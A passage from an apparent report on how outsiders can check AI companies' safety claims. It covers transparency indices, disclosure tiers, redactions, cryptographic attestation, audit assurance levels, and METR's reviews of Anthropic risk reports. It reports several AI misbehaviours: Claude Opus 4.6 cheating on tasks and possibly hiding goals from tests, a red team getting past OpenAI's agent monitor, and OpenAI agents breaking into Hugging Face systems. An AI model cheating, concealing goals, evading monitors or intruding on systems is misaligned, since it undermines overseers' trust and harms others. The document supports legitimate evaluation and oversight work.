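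A model card can have a section on safety without making a claim that readers can check. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that about 65% included a safety evaluation, though often a superficial one. More than 90% described the model's architecture and metrics.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A regulator may also want to compare companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to whistleblower policy. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

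The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a loss of transparency. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed. But some evidence for a real decline doesn't depend on the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

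No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. References to a 2026 paper are to the 2025 index, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

For someone tracing a safety claim, a few of the indicators matter more than the total.

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
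| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 1 |
| Outside parties it contracted to test for risks | 5 |
| Its risk thresholds | 7 |
| Tests of how well its mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 0 |
| Overlap between its training data and its capability tests | 0 |

Seven companies published thresholds, but only four published risk results when they released their models, so at least three gave readers no results at release to compare with their thresholds. Google isn't among the four, although Reed and colleagues graded its chemical and biological results. The two findings needn't conflict, because the index counts only results published at release.

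The low figures for code and prompts are partly due to the standard. Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if its code and prompts are public, and a company can't safely publish those for questions about making a weapon. That reason doesn't apply to the last row, because a company can measure how many test questions were in its training data and publish the percentage without revealing the questions or the data. If the overlap is large, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill, and none of the 13 gave readers a way to check.

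The total score is a poor guide for a buyer comparing companies' safety claims. Writer came second overall but met 40% of the indicators on risks and the same share on mitigations. OpenAI scored in the middle group overall but met 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on mitigations.

### What a blank in the grading sheet means

A missing detail can mean that the company didn't do something, did it but didn't publish it, or published it somewhere the grader didn't look. Six companies in the index didn't submit reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and also gave the task to an AI agent. For each company, the agent found additional information on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators that the researchers had missed, and the researchers found more than the agent on 4 to 16. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to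 filter out.

Wan and colleagues then sent every company its draft scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The models and their tests were the same before and after, so the increase is not new evidence of how well any company tested its model. But a company willing to spend time on the process will look more transparent than one that isn't, and it becomes more transparent to readers if it publishes its answers.

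Graders also disagree about what a document contains. Two people scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4%, leaving 138 disagreements, or more than ten per company, before discussion. Some of that agreement was due to chance. If both scorers awarded about 31 points in 100, roughly the average before the companies replied, they would have agreed 57% of the time at random, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.75. That is respectable, but the scorers belonged to one research team, used indicators the team had designed, and had only two grades to choose from. STREAM has three grades and longer criteria, and Reed and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree with some of its criteria.

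Small differences between two reports' scores mean little, especially when different people graded them. If one report meets 11 criteria and another meets 9, a second grader could easily reverse the order. A difference on a particular criterion is more useful, because anyone can check whether the report gives a detail such as the model version or the confidence interval. The grader should write "not found" instead of "not done", list the documents searched, and ask the developer for any missing details that the safety claim depends on. If the developer supplies them, the grader should ask for them to be added to the published report too, because other readers can't use a private reply to trace the claim.

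## Evidence that cannot be published

Some details that a grader marks "not found" are missing for a good reason. Publishing them could help an attacker, leak them into the training data of later models, or reveal a trade secret. Publication can also draw attention to a harmful method that people hadn't considered, a risk that specialists call an *attention hazard*.

These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Test questions that might leak into training data should be kept off the web, but a company can still show them to a regulator. Trade secrets have to be kept from competitors but can be shared with a government institute. Every additional reader is a risk only when the material is hazardous. A company that withholds something should therefore say which reason applies.

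Most of the chain can stay public. An attacker might learn something from Larch's test items, raw outputs, marking scheme and parts of its elicitation, but Larch could publish its threshold, scoring rule, checkpoint and number of refusals without helping anyone break into a network. Its options for the rest run from open to closed. It can publish the material with the dangerous words removed, show the full version to an outsider who reports on it publicly, or use cryptography or special hardware to prove certain facts about it. If it can do none of these, it can keep the material secret and claim less.

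### The industry's reporting tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, proposed rules on who should see which information about biological tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on expert discussions and the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers and marks with an asterisk those that may move to another tier depending on the results.

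| Tier | Who may see it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; methods in outline; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; scaffolding, fine-tuning and other enhancements\* |
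| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to act on it, such as evaluators or national security agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

Much of what a safety claim depends on is in the second tier. A reader with only the public tier would see the score and the company's overall risk level, but not the detailed reasoning that connects them. STREAM asks for that reasoning in the public report, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because it asks for much less than a full threat model. The sample text by McCaslin and colleagues describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 trying to make a dangerous pathogen, which gives an attacker no useful information.

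Many of the Forum's experts wanted companies to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that companies publish the hours spent on elicitation and the general approach, such as whether the model had tools.

The Forum would keep an exploitable weakness private until the developer has fixed it, which is sensible in a single case. But if companies publish details mainly when the results are reassuring, readers get a biased sample. A company can limit this bias by committing before the test to publish a minimum set of details, whatever the results.

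Some experts also argue for more openness when a company claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. The model's failed answers reveal little, and outsiders have more need to check a claim when a release depends on it. This argument supports publishing the model's answers more than the test questions, since the company will want to reuse the questions on its next model, which may be more capable.

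### Shrinking the claim to fit the evidence

The tiers proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues determine how much a claim can support as well as who may see the evidence.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase risk | Prompts, code, marking scheme, data or a substitute, model version, and instructions for a rerun | Any conclusion the evidence would ordinarily justify |
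| Controlled | Release would be risky, but outsiders can review the evidence in confidence | Private access for reviewers; a public summary, the reasons for redaction, and the reviewers' statement of what they covered | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and why neither of the other tiers is possible | Background only, never a statement that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

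Vishwarupe and colleagues call the adjustment in the last column *right-scaling*. For Larch, it might produce these three versions of the same claim:

- Public: "Larch solved 35% of the attempts at the 40 tasks published with this report, which is below our threshold of 50%."
- Controlled: "Larch scored below our threshold on 40 unpublished tasks. An outside panel read the tasks and transcripts, and its statement is attached."
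- Restricted: "We ran unpublished break-in tests before releasing Larch. Nobody outside the company has examined them, and we don't offer them as evidence that Larch is below our threshold."

Few companies would want to print the last version, which gives them a reason to find a reviewer.

The rule could also lead companies to choose worse tests. As an example of evidence too dangerous for confidential review, Vishwarupe and colleagues give a live test of whether a model helps with weapons of mass destruction. A company that ran such a test could claim less from it than a rival could from a harmless quiz, so it might run the quiz instead. The problem is smaller if few tests belong in the restricted tier. Governments already arrange confidential peer review of classified research, so a national institute could probably review most of what a company can test.

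### The confidential panel

For the controlled tier, Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to set up a panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms. Members could be academics who have had no funding from a frontier company for two years, staff of national AI safety institutes, or researchers from evaluation organisations that don't get most of their money from one developer. They would have to withdraw from a case if they had recent funding from the submitting organisation, held a significant stake in it, had close family working there, or had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years.

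The conference would choose a secure host, such as a national institute, so that authors couldn't look for a lenient one. The authors would send their material to the host, which would remove their names. Panel members would read the material there without taking copies, and the host would log their access. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with the paper.

In the hypothetical Frontier-7B submission, the private package contains the full prompts and their origin, the grader's instructions, the reasons for the threshold, the score on each prompt, and a hash of the checkpoint. The panel finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" and adds three caveats. One is that the developer did not account for the grader's 8% disagreement with human judges in the threshold calculation. A real panel should redo the calculation with that disagreement included,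 or make its approval conditional on this being done, because readers of the public statement cannot do it themselves.

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would need 200 to 300 hours to review five papers. This excludes the cost of the secure facilities, which the hosts would pay. That is 40 to 60 hours a paper, or roughly 6 to 12 for each member. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, or around 640 hours. Although that review covered a whole safety case, a panel with less than a tenth of the time could do little more than check that the evidence matches the claim. Claims without hazardous content could go to a single reviewer.

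The penalties depend on what the authors did wrong:

- If they justify their choice of tier poorly, they have to revise the paper.
- If they refuse to move a claim to the tier the reviewers assign, the conference's summary review treats the claim as weaker and the published paper carries a "Restricted Claim" label.
- If they asked for confidential review in bad faith, the conference rejects the paper without further review and refers the case to senior organisers.

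Vishwarupe and colleagues propose all this to one conference, NeurIPS, in a position paper that doesn't bind it. They suggest starting with only the claim inventory and a checklist, piloting the panel in the second year with at most five papers, and adding labels and penalties in the third. Even if NeurIPS adopted everything, a company could still publish a model report on its own website without facing these penalties. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but companies usually justify a release in model reports. A regulator or a large buyer could apply the same tiers to those reports.

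### A third party's statement about omitted details

A company can use STREAM's lighter arrangement, attestation by an independent body, in its next model report. It loses no marks for omitting a sensitive detail if the report confirms that the company has shared the detail with that body and includes the body's statement. McCaslin and colleagues identify the criteria most likely to need this, but allow it for any criterion if the company reasonably believes that publishing would be against the public interest.

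They require only that the statement be relevant to the missing information. "We have received the test questions" might meet that requirement, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. A more useful statement about Larch might be: "We read all 40 tasks and ran ten of them. The simulated server failed in three of those ten. We did not check the transcripts or the choice of threshold." Readers would then know what the reviewer did and found, and which links nobody outside the company has examined.

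Often, only the hazardous details need to be removed before publication. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question that asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the names of the pathogen and the trait blacked out. In the sample answer, a label marks the removal of four steps, about 600 words in total. The company also states that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. These details let a reader judge how demanding the test is without learning how to enhance the pathogen.

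### The redacted report on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, has a public version and a private one. Anthropic used the model heavily itself and released it only to selected customers. The report considers whether the model's autonomous actions might contribute to serious harm later on, and concludes that the risk is very low but higher than for previous models.

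Anthropic removed text from the public version that would have increased the risk of misuse, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Its internal Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly could read the full text. Anthropic said it would also give the full text to some external reviewers, and would ask all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

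A redaction can prevent readers from tracing a safety claim to the evidence behind it. Anthropic argues that its earlier models showed no sign of coherent harmful goals, and that Mythos Preview resembles them in the aspects of development most relevant to whether a model has such goals. It gives this argument less weight than before because the model's capabilities increased more than between previous releases. In a footnote at this point, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property, but the footnote doesn't identify the subject of that content. If the missing text describes how the development process changed, readers need it to judge the argument.

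No outside review of this report seems to have appeared. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, a review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers its report "significantly redacted". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the first condition if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Anthropic judges both conditions itself. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company changed its rules on outside review after the Mythos Preview report came out. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

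There is better evidence about the redactions in Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public and full versions. It considered the redactions' scope and stated reasons, the balance between company and public interests, and whether the hidden text affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. It found five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. One of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

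METR learned more from asking Anthropic questions than from reading the redacted passages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. It disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems. Neither fact was in the risk report, and readers know about them only because METR published them. METR became less worried about the failed scan after hearing that people had checked the unscanned tasks, but the problems with the experiment made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in others. Because the risk report didn't mark these omissions as it would a redaction, comparing its redacted and unredacted versions would not reveal them. A reviewer should therefore also ask what the company left out of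 both versions.

Even that may miss a problem that the company hasn't noticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had been off for contractors who rate its models' answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, puts the gap at eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so anyone given the full report would have found no mention of those platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk in February as low instead of very low.

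### What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

Technical attestation lets a company prove certain facts about hidden evidence without relying entirely on a reviewer's word. There are four main methods.

A company can make a *hash commitment* to its test set, as it can to a registered plan, by giving an outsider the file's hash before the run. It should first add a long random string to the file so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents. A reviewer who later receives the file and the string can check that they produce the same hash.

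The company can also hash each task separately, each with its own random string, and combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It can then show a reviewer any single task, along with the few hashes that link it to the final one, and keep the others secret. Suppose the simulated server is broken in 12 of Larch's 40 tasks and a reviewer picks five tasks at random. The chance of missing all the broken ones is:

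(28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.15

A reviewer who reads an eighth of the test therefore has an 85% chance of seeing at least one broken task. This holds only if the company commits to the tasks before the reviewer chooses which ones to read, and if the reviewer can recognise a broken server.

*Signed logs* protect the record of the run. The testing software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Each entry also includes the hash of the one before, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. The company sends the last hash to an outsider when the run ends, so it can't rebuild the chain afterwards without detection.

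The third method is to run the evaluation inside *secure hardware*, a processor with a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The company and an outside tester first agree on the evaluation program. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Once both sides have checked that signature, the company sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted tasks. The program runs the test and releases only the score and a signed record of the hashes of the model and the tasks. This keeps the model's parameters hidden from the tester and the tasks hidden from the company.

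A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The company publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, runs the test, and produces a proof that this model gets the stated score on the committed questions under the stated scoring program. Anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters or the questions.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves unproved |
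|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | These are the tasks the company fixed earlier | That the model ever took them, or that the company didn't commit to several sets and reveal the most convenient |
| Signed log | The holder of the key signed these records, and nobody has changed them since | That the entries were true when the company wrote them, or that there were no other runs |
| Secure hardware | This program tested this model on these tasks and produced this score | That the chip has no exploitable flaw, or that customers get the same model |
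| Zero-knowledge proof | This computation produces this score | That anything outside the computation, such as a simulated network, worked as described, or that customers get the same model |

Hashes and signatures take almost no computing. Secure hardware requires suitable chips and some engineering, but the model can run at close to its normal speed. Producing a zero-knowledge proof generally takes many times more computing than the run itself, so these proofs suit a short test of a small model better than hours of work by a large one using tools.

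None of the four methods can show that the test was good. The company could have committed to Larch's 40 tasks with the broken servers included, left the refusal training on, used its plain prompt, and run everything inside secure hardware. Every check would have passed, and the 35% would still have been a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model. Someone who understands cyberattacks has to read the tasks and the elicitation record.

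The methods are most useful for connecting a reviewer's judgement to the published score. The reviewer can include the hash of the tasks in a public statement, and secure hardware can then show that the company tested the model on those tasks and no others. If the company also ran its public service on hardware that reports the model's hash, customers could confirm that they were using the tested version.

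### Leaks, capture and too much secrecy

Any outside review lets more people see dangerous material. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that reviewers would work in a secure environment with logged access and no copies. These precautions make it hard to steal a whole test set, but a reviewer could still remember a question. The added risk also depends on how many people already have access. When a company lets its technical staff read the hidden text, as Anthropic did with the Mythos Preview report, seven more readers add little risk. Far fewer people may have seen the actual prompts from a weapons test, so a company could show the reviewer only a random sample of those, as in the hash example.

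Capture is harder to prevent because few people are qualified to review these tests, and many of them have worked with the companies or hope to. Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on fixed terms and their conflict-of-interest rules, but each rule shrinks an already small pool of reviewers. Papers in this field often have dozens of authors, so the ban on recent co-authors could exclude many of the best-qualified people. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let industry researchers advise without a vote when no voting member has the expertise, if the panel's statement discloses it.

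METR's work shows that a reviewer who depends on a company for access can still criticise it in public. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim about automated research. This is one organisation and one company, and a reviewer that had softened its findings would leave no such evidence. METR also marks the objections it dropped because of information Anthropic shared privately. Other reviewers should do the same, because otherwise the public can't tell an objection that the company answered from one that nobody raised.

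The last objection is that companies will use safety as an excuse to hide whatever is embarrassing or valuable. The tiers partly address this, because reviewers can challenge the choice of tier and withholding more evidence limits what a company can claim. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic openly gave commercial reasons for four of its five redactions, and METR found those reasons acceptable. But a trade secret doesn't justify as much secrecy as a weapons protocol. A company could nearly always show a trade secret to a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement.

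Secrecy also tends to last longer than the reason for it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A company could similarly give every redaction a review date, and publish the redacted text once the model is no longer in use or competitors have caught up with the method.

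## Having outsiders check the claim

"Independent experts tested this model" can mean that someone spent four days prompting it or months inside the company reading its records. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that an audit doesn't hold anyone to account by itself. It gives regulators, courts and the public information to act on, and they can't use that information unless they know which parts of the claim the outsider examined.

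### Four kinds of outside check

| Job | Links of the trace it checks | What the outsider would do for Larch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the developer's test | Score, grading, raw outputs | Run the same 40 tasks again and probably get about 35% | Broken servers and weak prompting, which the rerun would repeat |
| Run a new test | Test items, elicitation | Set fresh break-ins, with refusals removed | Whether 50% was a sensible threshold |
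| Review the reasoning | Threshold, claim, decision | Ask whether tasks done alone can support "safe to release" | False records that the reviewer takes on trust |
| Audit the procedures | Checkpoint, completeness of the raw outputs, decision | Confirm that the company released the version it tested, kept every run and followed its own release rule | Whether the rule was any good |

A company could truthfully call any of these an external assessment. The Frontier Model Forum groups outside assessments by purpose, which may be to confirm a company's claims, to add an independent method or to supply expertise the company lacks. Readers tracing a claim need a more specific description, because a successful rerun of Larch's test would provide no evidence about the company's decision to release the model.

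Outsiders often run new tests but rarely audit procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to companies making claims too vague for an auditor to verify. A developer that has written a claim inventory and a decision rule has therefore done some of the auditor's preparation. Outsiders can also test safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

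### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
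|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, with filters switched off on request; some internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals; full safety cases, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
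| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

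The conclusions in the table are shortened from examples by Brundage and colleagues, who call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

For Larch, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would matter most. An AAL-1 auditor could switch off the model's filters and try harder prompts, but would have to take the company's word that the version under test was the one on sale. At AAL-2, the auditor would check this by comparing statistical "signatures" of the two versions. An AAL-2 audit should also catch a company that ran a test five times and published only the best result.

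The higher levels cover the whole company to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, which means treating a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. An auditor might confirm that the public version of Larch is well protected while a version made for one large customer has weaker filters. The company might also give the public version a new tool a week after the audit. An audit report should therefore state which changes would make it out of date.

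Some of the people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work if companies adopted its proposals. That doesn't make the levels wrong, but companies and regulators should want to see trials showing that an AAL-2 audit finds problems an AAL-1 audit misses. Brundage and colleagues also want pilots, mainly of the two highest levels.

### The AEF-1 standard

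AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce, SecureBio and four other organisations founded in December 2025. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows each of the standard's five parts.

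| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio says it does | What this helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests versions as close as possible to the released one, asks for others without safety filters or safety training, and says in public if its access was inadequate | Checkpoint and elicitation |
| Minimal conflicts of interest | Sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, never on terms that depend on the results, and discloses whether it was paid | Whether it had a reason to be lenient |
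| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing; developers see the report early so that they can point out confidential material | Whether the developer picked an easy test |
| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, scores, model versions and dates of access | Test items and score |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous or proprietary details and says whether this affects the conclusions; developers may not remove unfavourable findings | Whether the missing evidence matters |

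SecureBio's reports show how much these disclosures help. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) reported testing two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9 with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. Readers can therefore tell that the high scores are for the model without that filter. The results in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* are for a checkpoint "stated to be" the one that best represented the launch version. Readers can tell from this wording that SecureBio relied on a statement for this link and had not confirmed it.

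SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions to itself. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the withheld ones, the developer may have trained on the shared ones. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. But developers can't point out faulty questions without seeing results for individual questions.

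A disclosure standard can't make a developer give evaluators good conditions. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model over five business days but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work and published the shortfall, which at least warns readers not to treat the result as a full assessment.

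### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record of the circumstances of an evaluation, either as a separate document or as a section of a model report. The record covers six kinds of context, and for each one evaluators should also explain their choices, assumptions and the limits of their findings. The paper also scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one.

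| Context | What the evaluator should report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise, background and track record | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The kind of access, and the time, computing power and money available | 0.35 |
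| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators, who paid them and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. According to the scores for individual reports, 13 did not cover access and resources, 17 did not cover integrity, and none covered either topic comprehensively.

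Thirteen of the 20 reports were developers' own documents, so readers already know who employed the testers. But the seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's institute) all scored zero on integrity too, and the information matters most in those reports. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest. All 20 reports came out before AEF-1, and SecureBio's recent reports would probably score better on access and integrity.

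### One review from start to finish

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually easy to follow. Besides assessing the redactions, METR published its timetable, a rating for each claim and a list of the objections it dropped.

A small METR team received the unredacted draft on February 11, 2026, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic supplied a revised report on March 3, and METR submitted its updated review for clearance the next day. METR published both versions of the review on March 12.

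Anthropic's argument rested on four main claims, which METR rated as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
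| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Agree |

The finding of no evidence is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden its goals. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't examined in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. In its own tests of how long a software task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR hadn't checked the two models in the same way, so the counts can't be fairly compared. Still, the tests gave METR examples of misbehaviour that a reviewer working only from Anthropic's documents would not have had.

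After Anthropic's revision, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic should say which abilities a model would need for sabotage, in terms that a test could refute. METR kept its doubts about the third claim.

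Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows why reviewers need the underlying records. The sabotage report also relied on the survey, and in March METR raised only a minor objection to how Anthropic had described the result. For a second review, on automated research, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations with participants. METR learned only then that one participant had never directly answered the key question, and it rated the inaccurate wording a significant issue.

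The second review lasted from March 6 to April 27, and METR (2026) published it on May 8. It again had two versions, one for the report as it stood and one for the report with the corrections METR expected. Anthropic was to disclose the missing answer and add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR never saw the conversations, so even this review relied partly on Anthropic's account of its own follow-up.

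### Who pays the evaluator

Payment by the company under review can threaten an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Under guidance in other fields, a firm's independence is often considered threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that specializes in frontier AI may be unable to stay below that level because there are so few developers.

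An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but NPR quotes its disclosure that early access to models and free use of them encourage "a cordial relationship". METR has also disclosed that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Another part of Accenture already helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

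Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and the paper doesn't recommend one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

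A common fund would stop an evaluator's income from depending on satisfying one client. But the Forum represents the developers, so somebody else would have to choose the evaluators. The evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test its next model. Only a law or a large buyer's contract that required the developer to give access would remove the pressure to please it.

### Short windows

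SecureBio had four days with Astra, and other evaluators also face short timelines. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

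Investigations after an incident can be rushed too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, and according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators who do this should report the agents' error rate, as developers should for an automatic grader.

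Brundage and colleagues propose spreading the work over the year. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes release decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would monitor for smaller changes between reviews. An evaluator who already knew the company's tests and release rule could then spend the short time before a launch on whatever was new in the model.

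### Vetoes and redactions

The agreement for METR's two spring reviews allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic didn't, and its only intervention led METR to reword one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. METR disclosed the veto and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared.

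Anthropic accepted such an agreement in October. It gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove information in set categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks each redaction was justified. This is much more access than AAL-1 provides, but the excluded categories keep it below AAL-3, at which an auditor may examine anything.

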